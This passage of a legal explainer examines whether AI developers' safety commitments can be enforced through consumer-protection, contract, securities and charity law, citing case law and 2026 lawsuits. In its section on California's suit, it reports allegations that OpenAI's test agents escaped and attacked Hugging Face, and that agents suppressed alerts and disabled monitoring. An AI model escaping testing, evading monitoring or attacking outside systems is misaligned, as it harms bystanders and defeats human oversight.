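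| Fraudulent | The practice is likely to deceive members of the public | Acme's sentence about monitoring |

Despite its name, the fraudulent branch doesn't require proof that Acme knew the sentence was false. The unfair branch is the least predictable because California's courts have used several tests for it in consumer cases.

### Puffery and fact

Puffery is praise or aspiration too vague for the law to treat as a statement of fact. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a federal appeals court considered advertisements for a slow-growing grass. It held that "Less is More" was puffery, but that "50% Less Mowing" was a specific claim that a competitor could prove false.

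AI companies' safety statements range just as widely. The table lists four statements that OpenAI made to the press in 2026, ordered from vague to specific. They come from Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Fortune (2026), and Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

| OpenAI's statement | Kind | Evidence that it was misleading | Reported by |
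|---|---|---|---|
| "We take misalignment seriously" | Puffery | Almost nothing would do | Boone |
| It was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" | Opinion that implies some basis | Advice from its own lawyers that it was breaking the law | Fortune |
| ChatGPT's version for teenagers has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm | Fact about what exists and what it is for | Records showing that the safeguards were off, or that OpenAI knew they didn't work | Levy |
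| Teenagers who use ChatGPT spend under 15 minutes a day on it, on average | Measured fact | Usage logs | Levy |

Even an accurate figure can mislead. If 95 teenagers use a chatbot for five minutes a day and five use it for three hours, the average is just under 14 minutes. A parent who heard only the average would not learn about the five heavy users, who are probably the ones most at risk.

Puffery can also add to a misleading impression. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), a federal appeals court considered packaging for toddler snacks that showed fruit the snacks didn't contain. The court thought the word "nutritious" might be puffery by itself, but refused to disregard it because it contributed to the deceptive packaging as a whole. "We take misalignment seriously" might likewise count toward deception if a company put it above a false account of its monitoring.

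### Privacy promises and Nike's factories

The FTC has brought cases over website promises since the late 1990s, mostly about privacy. Eli Lilly, which makes the antidepressant Prozac, told subscribers to its email reminder service that it protected their privacy. In June 2001 an employee sent a message that showed all 669 subscribers one another's email addresses. The FTC alleged that Lilly's claim was deceptive because the company had not trained or supervised the employee properly.

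Microsoft settled similar charges in 2002 over Passport, a service for signing in to websites. The FTC alleged that Microsoft had overstated Passport's security, but not that anyone had broken into it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that exaggerates its monitoring could face a case even if no model has escaped.

The FTC later applied the same approach to AI sold for physical safety, alleging in 2024 that Evolv had misled schools about how reliably its scanners detect weapons. The settlement gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts.

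All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the statements were deceptive. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting money back for consumers. But a settlement order can make a loose promise enforceable, because the FTC can seek penalties from a company that breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

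The most useful precedent for safety frameworks and blog posts is Kasky v. Nike. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of using sweatshops in Asia, and Nike defended the factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), alleging that Nike had lied about wages and working conditions. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, where the First Amendment protects even mistaken statements.

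In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three, holding that Nike's statements about its factories were commercial speech because Nike sold shoes, its audience included people who bought them, and it was describing facts about its own business. Governments may punish misleading commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it without deciding the case, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. No court ruled on whether Nike's statements were true.

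A developer's account of how it contains its experimental models would probably meet the same test, because the developer sells AI, its customers read the account, and the account describes the developer's own operations. An executive's essay about what Congress should do would not meet the test.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The case grew out of the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the state's figures in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents took part in a message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days.

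The deception claim is about what OpenAI had said beforehand. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "repeatedly assured users and the public that it implemented appropriate safeguards" throughout development. According to the state, OpenAI said it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, monitored them robustly, and had test environments secure enough to hold them.

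The state alleges that none of this was true. For weeks, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and by its own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Headwaters Wire reports a further allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for.

That allegation lets the state use the Preparedness Framework against OpenAI even if SB 53 doesn't cover it. The state needs to show only that people who read the framework would have believed the monitoring existed, not that the framework bound OpenAI. OpenAI's best answer may be that a framework describes what a company intends to do. That answer fits "we will monitor" better than "we monitor," which says the monitoring is already happening.

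The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The gap looks bad, but it doesn't prove deception. OpenAI had no general duty to tell the public about every incident. An omission is deceptive if it makes something else the company said misleading, so it matters how OpenAI presented the 27 incidents. If it already knew of 80, "We found 27 incidents" would be misleading, but "Here are 27 examples" probably would not be. OpenAI may also have discovered some incidents later, or used a broader definition when it answered the state.

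Investigators could settle this with OpenAI's internal records, but the state says it doesn't have enough of them. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state complains in the lawsuit that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

California also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that interferes with rights a whole community shares, such as polluting a river. This claim doesn't require a false statement, so the state could win even if OpenAI had described its testing honestly. OpenAI also couldn't resolve the claim by editing its website.

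Californian governments have used the theory successfully before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held three companies responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million, 19 years after the case began. That hazard was ongoing because the paint was still on the walls, but OpenAI can argue that the July attack is over and that it has since rebuilt its test environments.

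The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the practices and end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. The court orders could matter most. For example, a judge might require OpenAI to keep dangerous tests off the internet, and OpenAI could then be held in contempt for abandoning a practice it had advertised.

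OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July, OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions.

This is a fair point about the nuisance claim, since a court might hesitate to make one company stop what all its rivals do, but it is a weak answer to the deception claim. If OpenAI said it watched its tests constantly and it did not, the escapes at Anthropic and Meta don't make the statement true. OpenAI's openness since July should help it more. Boone notes that the state relies partly on OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Anyone who read that report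 could hardly have still believed that the monitoring was airtight.

### Whether California is suing under SB 53

The front page of the complaint cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a nuisance, but it does not cite SB 53. In its summary of the case, the state says it aims to enforce "California's consumer protection laws" and end the nuisance (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). The state seeks the UCL's penalty of $2,500, not SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

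California could still use SB 53 through the UCL's unlawful branch, which doesn't require a plaintiff to list the other law on the front page. But the state has not made SB 53 a separate claim, and it had good reasons to rely on the UCL instead, which lets it avoid two arguments. The attack apparently fell far short of the harm that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, and the state would also have had to establish which of OpenAI's two frameworks counted.

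OpenAI might reply that the Legislature decided in SB 53 what to require of AI developers, and that the state can't use an older, vaguer law to demand more. California's Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). It held that the UCL can't be used against conduct that another law clearly permits, but that a law doesn't permit something merely by failing to forbid it. SB 53 doesn't permit developers to let their models hack other companies, so this defence seems unlikely to succeed.

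Because of this choice, a judge could decide the whole case without saying what it means to comply with a safety framework. Developers, and groups such as the Midas Project that accuse them of violations, would still have no ruling on SB 53 to guide them.

### What counts as one violation

The UCL doesn't define what counts as a violation, so penalties of up to $2,500 per violation could add up to almost any total. The figures below use the maximum penalty against both defendants.

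| What the court counts | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Hostile actions by those agents | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Californians who read a misleading statement (hypothetical) | 1 million | $5 billion |

Counting incidents, agents or hostile actions measures how much harm OpenAI's testing did, so those counts fit a claim of unfairness better than one of deception. When a company misleads people, courts tend to count the people or the messages. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. But the trial judge in *People v. Overstock.com* (2017) counted days, and the retailer's penalty for exaggerating its discounts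 came to $6.8 million.

A judge must also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and how much the defendant can afford, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines limits the total. A $5 billion penalty is therefore very unlikely. But if both defendants paid the maximum, California could match the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53 with only 200 violations.

### The other cases

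In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office became the first to sue OpenAI over such claims, under the state's deceptive practices act. It alleges that the company aggressively marketed ChatGPT while hiding serious risks, Fortune (2026) reported. It also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land.

Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Iowa alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers.

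These are more conventional consumer cases than California's. The people allegedly harmed were using the product that OpenAI had described to them, so the states should find it easier to show that the statements mattered. In California's case, Hugging Face was a bystander, and most of its users had probably never read anything about OpenAI's test environments.

Some of the eight states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless it can be shown to align with human values. They may struggle to get this, because a court order normally has to fit the violation, and a misleading claim about a chatbot for teenagers is a weak basis for controlling a company's research.

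**The nonprofits' suit.** On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* bases its case on the companies' own warnings rather than on false reassurance. It quotes warnings such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and adds that "Defendants are not wrong". It argues that a business that believes this and carries on is endangering the public. A candid warning therefore protects a company against a charge of deception but can become evidence that the company knew its work was dangerous, which gives executives an unfortunate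 reason to say less.

The nonprofits also face an obstacle that the states do not. Kasky could sue Nike without having lost anything, but in 2004 California's voters limited private UCL suits to people who have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that staff time an organization spends responding to a company's practice can count as such a loss, as long as the time isn't spent preparing the lawsuit. Even if the nonprofits can show such a loss, few judges would be willing to halt most of an industry under a general consumer law.

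In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children. The FTC uses such orders to study an industry, and receiving one does not mean a company has been accused of wrongdoing. But the FTC could learn from the answers where a company's internal evidence differs from its advertising.

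States have already used the same approach against Meta over Facebook and Instagram. In October 2023, 33 states sued together in federal court, alleging that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for young people when its own research suggested otherwise. A year later, the judge let much of the case proceed. She held that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, blocked some claims about how the platforms worked but not claims that Meta's own statements were misleading.

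In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. Levy reports that in August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims from nearly every state. The settlement shows how much such claims can be worth when states can compare internal documents with public statements, though it is not a ruling that Meta broke the law.

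The states suing OpenAI still have to prove their allegations. OpenAI's acknowledgment of more than 80 incidents may be the closest thing they have to Meta's internal research.

### The defences

OpenAI could argue that words like "appropriate" and "robust" express opinions. That is a reasonable defence of "appropriate safeguards", because engineers disagree about what is appropriate. It works less well for a claim of constant oversight, which is false if nobody was watching for long periods.

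OpenAI could also argue that nobody relied on what it said about testing. This would be a serious problem for a private plaintiff, because the California Supreme Court held in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) that a person suing over a deceptive statement under the UCL must have relied on it. The Attorney General doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement. A lack of reliance might still reduce how much OpenAI has to repay, since customers who never saw the statement didn't pay because of it.

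OpenAI's free speech defence would depend on which statement the state challenged. After *Kasky*, OpenAI would struggle to defend a false description of its own test environment. Its predictions about AI and its views on regulation have much stronger protection, so if a complaint challenged them alongside factual descriptions, a court could reject some of its examples.

Federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, is the least certain defence because it depends on what Congress does. Congress has so far not regulated AI, and a president can't override state law just by announcing a national policy. Even a federal safety statute might not block deception claims. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), smokers sued under Maine's consumer law over cigarettes the manufacturer had described as "light". Federal law barred states from imposing their own health-based rules on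 cigarette advertising, but the Supreme Court let the case continue, by five votes to four, because the duty not to deceive applies to every business. AI companies that want a different result would need Congress to expressly override general consumer laws.

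## Check whether anyone can sue on the promise itself

A court could stop Acme from advertising round-the-clock monitoring, but the hospital that believed the advertisement would still have no monitoring at weekends. To get the monitoring, or compensation for going without it, the hospital needs its own right to enforce the promise. It almost certainly has that right if it put the promise in a signed contract, but almost certainly not if it only read Acme's website. Employees, investors, officials and people injured by a model have other routes to court.

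### Members of the public

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance, something of value from each side, and terms definite enough for a court to apply. An announcement to the public can occasionally create one. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the maker of a flu remedy had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its product as directed and still caught flu. The advertisement said the company had put £1,000 in a bank to show that it was serious. Louisa Carlill used the product for weeks, caught flu and won her £100 in the English courts.

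Unlike the advertisement, which named a sum and asked readers to do something in return, a safety framework asks nothing of its readers, so there is usually nothing for them to accept. American courts have treated website policies similarly. After the September 11 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, although its website had told customers that it shared their details only with companies involved in their travel. In *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation* (2004), a federal court in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim. It considered the privacy statement too general to be a contract, and the passengers had not alleged that they read it.

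Even without a contract, a person who relied on a promise may be able to sue under promissory estoppel, which doesn't require them to have given anything in exchange. In California, the promise must be clear, the person's reliance on it must have been reasonable and foreseeable, and the reliance must have caused a loss.

Cecilia Barnes met that test well enough to continue her case. Her former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs, and strangers were coming to her workplace. A Yahoo executive phoned her and promised to take her complaint personally to the people who could remove the profiles. Nothing happened for about two months. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a federal appeals court let her sue on that promise, but said a general policy of monitoring the site would not have been enough. It also said a company can easily avoid this kind of liability by disclaiming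 any intention to be bound.

An AI developer's own recruits probably have the best chance of suing it this way. Suppose an engineer turned down a better-paid job in 2024 because an Anthropic manager told her that the company was bound to pause if its safeguards fell behind. She would have received a personal assurance, as Barnes did. But Anthropic describes its safety policy as voluntary and had always reserved the right to change it, so the company could argue that she should have read the policy before relying on what the manager said.

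Even if she won, she would not get a pause. Courts can limit the remedy in these cases to what the person lost by relying on the promise. In *Kajima v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), a builder bid for a public contract because the agency had promised to choose the lowest responsible bidder, but the agency chose someone else. The California Supreme Court let the builder recover the cost of preparing its bid but not the profit it would have made. The engineer might similarly recover some lost salary.

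### People outside the contract

A contract between two companies can give a right to someone who never signed it. Under the Restatement of Contracts, that person can enforce a promise only if the parties intended to give them a right to its performance, and it isn't enough that they would benefit from it.

In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied this test to a code of conduct much like a safety framework. In 1992, Wal-Mart wrote labor standards for its foreign suppliers and included them in its supply contracts. Workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart for failing to enforce the standards. They alleged that only 8% of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, that factories coached workers on what to tell the auditors, and that Wal-Mart pressed its inspectors to write favorable reports.

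The workers relied on a sentence in which Wal-Mart said that it "will undertake affirmative measures", such as inspections, to "implement and monitor" the standards. Although this reads like a promise, the court concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect and had not taken on a duty to do so. The sentence appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the paragraph described what would happen to a supplier that broke the standards but gave no consequence for Wal-Mart if it never inspected anyone. The suppliers had made their promise of decent conditions to Wal-Mart, so it gave the workers no claim against Wal-Mart.

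Safety frameworks contain many sentences like this. If Acme's contract with a cloud provider says that Acme "will monitor" how its customers use its models and may suspend any who misuse them, a court could easily read the clause as protecting Acme. That reading is less natural when the sentence is about Acme's own models rather than its customers' conduct, because a company doesn't need to reserve a right to inspect its own product.

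When a company makes a promise to a government, the people it was meant to help may also be unable to sue on it. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), several companies had taken federal money to train and employ disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles, and residents who qualified for the jobs sued when the companies didn't keep their promises. The California Supreme Court ruled against the residents because the government's purpose was to help the neighborhood as a whole, and the contracts specified what the companies would owe the government if they failed to perform. The residents had a much better case than a member of the public would have under the White House pledges, which involved no payment and named no beneficiaries.

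In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the same court restated the test. Helping the outsider must have been a motivating purpose of the contract, and letting the outsider sue must fit what the parties reasonably expected. A hospital could meet both conditions by stating in its contract with Acme that patients may enforce the monitoring promise. Acme's lawyers would object, and many commercial contracts contain a clause that bars outsiders from suing.

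### Customers with a signed contract

A customer with bargaining power can avoid nearly all these difficulties by having the promise written into its contract. Other customers will probably sign standard terms with an "entire agreement" clause, which means the signed document replaces anything the company said elsewhere, including on its website.

The contract should attach a dated copy of the framework's text, which stays the same until both sides agree to amend it. If the contract instead says that Acme will follow "its safety framework, as published on its website", Acme can change its obligations to the hospital by editing that page.

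Standard terms also tend to limit damages, often to a year's fees. Suppose the hospital pays Acme $200,000 a year, and an attack that monitoring would have caught costs it $10 million. The hospital could then recover at most 2% of its loss. A right to inspect Acme's monitoring records and to end the contract without a penalty might therefore be worth more to the hospital than a right to sue.

When the customer is a federal agency, the False Claims Act provides a stronger remedy. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An insider who knows about the falsehood can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

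This has already worked for computer security. Brian Markus, a former employee of the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had misrepresented how well it met the security requirements in its federal contracts. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022 without admitting liability, and Markus received $2.61 million. An AI developer that falsely certified to an agency that it ran certain safety tests could face the same kind of suit from one of its engineers. The engineer would have to show that the company knew the certification was false and, under *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), that the tests really mattered to the government's decision to pay. The case would be much weaker if the agency kept paying after it learned the truth.

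### People whom a model injures

Someone injured by an AI model can sue for negligence even if the developer promised nothing. The developer's safety policy matters as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Wildeford draws on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who describe three situations where such a suit might succeed: a developer carelessly creates a computer worm, its system pursues a goal in a harmful way, or the developer fails to take reasonable precautions against misuse.

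In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a driver died in a collision with a police car on an emergency call. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the police department's bulletins on emergency driving. But breaking an internal rule doesn't prove negligence, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. In *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors they could take Wal-Mart's employee manual as showing what ordinary care required. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It did not want to discourage companies from asking their staff to be more careful than the law demands.

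Both cases apply well to AI policies. If Acme wrote that it would retest dangerous models and then skipped a retest, a jury would probably hear about it. A court could still hold Acme responsible even if no other developer does retests. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

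The injured person also has to show that the retest would have prevented the injury. If the outside laboratory would have missed the flaw too, skipping the retest did not cause the harm. Someone who lost only money may have no claim. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that local businesses could not recover for lost customers alone.

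The workers in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* also sued for negligence, and lost because Wal-Mart had no duty to protect them from what independent factories did. An AI developer would find it harder to argue that it had no duty when it built the model and was running it itself. A company hacked by a developer's escaped test model, as Hugging Face was, therefore starts in a better position than those workers did.

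Courts generally won't let a plaintiff use safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the company was careless before it. OpenAI could therefore strengthen its framework after the Hugging Face incident without giving a plaintiff that argument.

### Investors

Investors usually sue over a false statement that affected the price of their shares, but they have had little success when the statement was a code of conduct. Hewlett-Packard promoted its ethics code heavily after a spying scandal in 2006. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an investigation found that he had submitted inaccurate expense reports to hide his relationship with a contractor. The share price fell, and a union pension fund sued. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court called such a code "inherently aspirational" and reasoned that publishing it did not imply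 that everyone at the company always obeyed it.

The court also noted that regulators effectively require listed companies to have such codes, so it made little sense to hold a company liable for publishing one whenever somebody broke it. Large AI developers could make the same argument, since SB 53 requires them to publish frameworks. The argument should be weaker for them, because SB 53 also requires them to follow their frameworks, and a named test with a date is much more concrete than advice to act with integrity.

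In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a health insurer had told investors it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare rules. Regulators later found serious failures and barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Another federal appeals court dismissed the investors' suit, calling the praise of compliance in Cigna's ethics pamphlet "a textbook example of puffery" and finding the statements in its annual reports too generic as well. Filing a vague statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission therefore doesn't make it enforceable.

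Putting a safety commitment in a prospectus matters when the commitment is specific. The State of AI, an online publication, points out that Anthropic has long been able to discuss existential risk with few consequences, and even to its commercial advantage, while a prospectus exposes the company to liability to the people who buy its shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, those buyers can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The claim depends on the text when the registration takes effect, so a sentence the company removes from a draft beforehand can't support it.

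### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the first version of its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares how Anthropic described faster AI research in this version and in the two later amendments.

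In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its own progress until after it happened. On 2 November, it said it had already failed to identify one in time. On 10 November, it announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which it contrasted with what it had observed from current models.

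The amendment of 2 November made a standard fix to Anthropic's warning, adding words that removed a weakness also at issue in *In re Alphabet* (2021). In that case, Google had discovered a bug that exposed the private data of people on its social network, Google+, but its parent company kept referring investors to warnings that such problems might occur. A federal appeals court held that a warning about what "could" happen can mislead when it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

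The announcement of 10 November is harder to challenge because it is a judgment about the future. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment, but an investor whose lawsuit got far enough could demand them.

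Such an investor might not care about safety. Faster research is good for Anthropic's business, so the investor would most likely complain that the company exaggerated the speedup. Someone worried about the danger would want to know whether Anthropic had understated it, but a shareholder whose shares went up has no loss to sue over.

Anthropic also did not promise investors any particular action on the threshold. It wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October version that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. An investor who read this could hardly claim to have expected Anthropic to pause alone.

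**The duty to balance interests.** Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". The public can't enforce this duty. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company need to hold 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue over it. Even then, if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, a court will accept their decision unless no sensible person would have made it.

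Shareholders would find it no easier to enforce the promise by voting, because the founders' special share will carry 50.1% of the ordinary votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. It makes sense to check this before buying, because a shareholder would have little power to change it afterwards.

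### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, so when it reorganized in October 2025 it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. After long negotiations with the company, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced its concessions in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025): charitable assets would serve their intended purpose, "safety will be prioritized", and OpenAI would stay in California.

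"Prioritized" would be almost impossible to enforce by itself. The conditions that Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, published the same day are more precise:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
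- The nonprofit's safety committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board.
- Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes to how the companies are governed.

The rule about directors is remarkable because it bars OpenAI's directors from weighing profit against safety, which Anthropic's directors may do. Violations would be hard to detect, since a director who wanted to release a model for the money could say that the mission needed the money, an argument OpenAI has often made. The committee's power is easier to verify, but it doesn't oblige the committee to stop anything, so OpenAI would have kept its word even if the committee approved every release.

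Unlike the White House pledges, these undertakings were part of an exchange. In return, two attorneys general dropped their objections to a deal worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Both officials already had the power to supervise charities, and they can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the terms. A member of the public who sued would probably fail, as the residents in *Martinez* did. The front page of California's November lawsuit does not mention the undertakings.

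### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and was one of its main early donors. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* puts his donations at $38 million, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* at about $44 million. He sued in 2024, arguing that his gifts created a charitable trust and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman broke it by turning OpenAI into a business.

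The charitable trust theory avoids some of the problems with contracts because it needs no bargain. A donor gives money for a purpose, and the recipient has to use it for that purpose. OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk had simply failed to get his way at OpenAI and sued only after founding a competitor.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. It rejected his argument that the limit should run from when he discovered the alleged wrongdoing. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed both claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury's role was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, and it didn't decide the claim that Microsoft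 had helped OpenAI break the trust.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that Musk announced his appeal the day after the verdict. He is right that nobody has decided whether OpenAI broke its promise. But time limits make safety commitments hard to enforce, because companies tend to move away from them gradually and in public. A person who waits to see whether a change turns out badly may lose the right to sue over it. Someone suing on a written contract in California generally has four years from the breach. A buyer suing over a registration statement has one year from when the error should have been apparent, and never more than three years from the offering.

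*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, treats the case as evidence that private individuals are poorly placed to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. It is strong evidence because Musk lost despite having money, inside knowledge and a personal history with the founders. An attorney general can subpoena the same documents and doesn't need to have donated anything.

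### The claimants compared

| Claimant | Legal ground | Main obstacle | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Contract | A published policy is rarely an offer | Damages |
| Employee or other person who relied on the promise | Promissory estoppel | The company reserved the right to change its policy | What the person lost by relying on it |
| Outsider to a contract | Third-party rights | The parties did not intend to let outsiders sue | Damages, or an order to perform |
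| Business customer | Breach of contract | Standard terms leave the promise out or limit damages | Capped damages, or a right to leave |
| Federal agency, or an insider suing for it | False Claims Act | Proving that the company knew and that the falsehood mattered | Three times the loss, plus penalties |
| Injured person | Negligence | Proving carelessness and that it caused the injury | Compensation |
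| Investor who lost money | Securities law | The statement was aspirational or an honest opinion | Compensation for the investment loss |
| Shareholder in a public benefit corporation | Directors' duty to balance interests | The minimum shareholding, and courts' deference to directors | A court order |
| State attorney general | Undertakings and charity law | Vague terms, and the office's willingness to act | A court order |
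| Donor or founder | Charitable trust | Time limits | Return of money or assets to the charity |

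## Compare the promise with the record

A customer deciding whether to believe a company's next safety promise can check whether it kept earlier ones. This takes much the same evidence as proving in a lawsuit that the company broke a promise, and some of that evidence is free. For example, if Acme promised to publish a test report within 30 days of each release, the customer needs only the release date, the date of the report, and the wording of the promise at the time.

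### How to check a promise

1. Find the version of the text in force on the day in question.
2. List the duties that had come due by then, leaving out any whose triggers the company had not met.
3. Look for dated public evidence on each duty, such as a model card, a change log or an archived web page.
4. Mark each duty as kept, broken, late or impossible to tell.

The wording of a pledge's scope can determine whether it applies to a company at all. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, when eight more companies joined the White House pledges in September 2023, the White House changed the scope from models beyond the industry frontier, as worded in July, to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Cohere, one of the eight, has never led the industry, so the July wording might never have applied to it, while the September wording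 covered its next flagship model.

In the fourth step, a missing report proves a breach if Acme promised to publish one, but not if Acme promised only to run the test.

### xAI and Grok 4

xAI signed the Seoul pledges in May 2024 and released its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025. The table applies the four steps to what it had promised by then.

| Promise | Due | What xAI did | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
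| Publish a safety framework by the summit in France (Seoul pledges) | February 2025 | Published a draft | Kept, if a draft counts |
| Publish a revised framework within three months (draft framework) | 10 May 2025 | Published it on 20 August | Late by 102 days |
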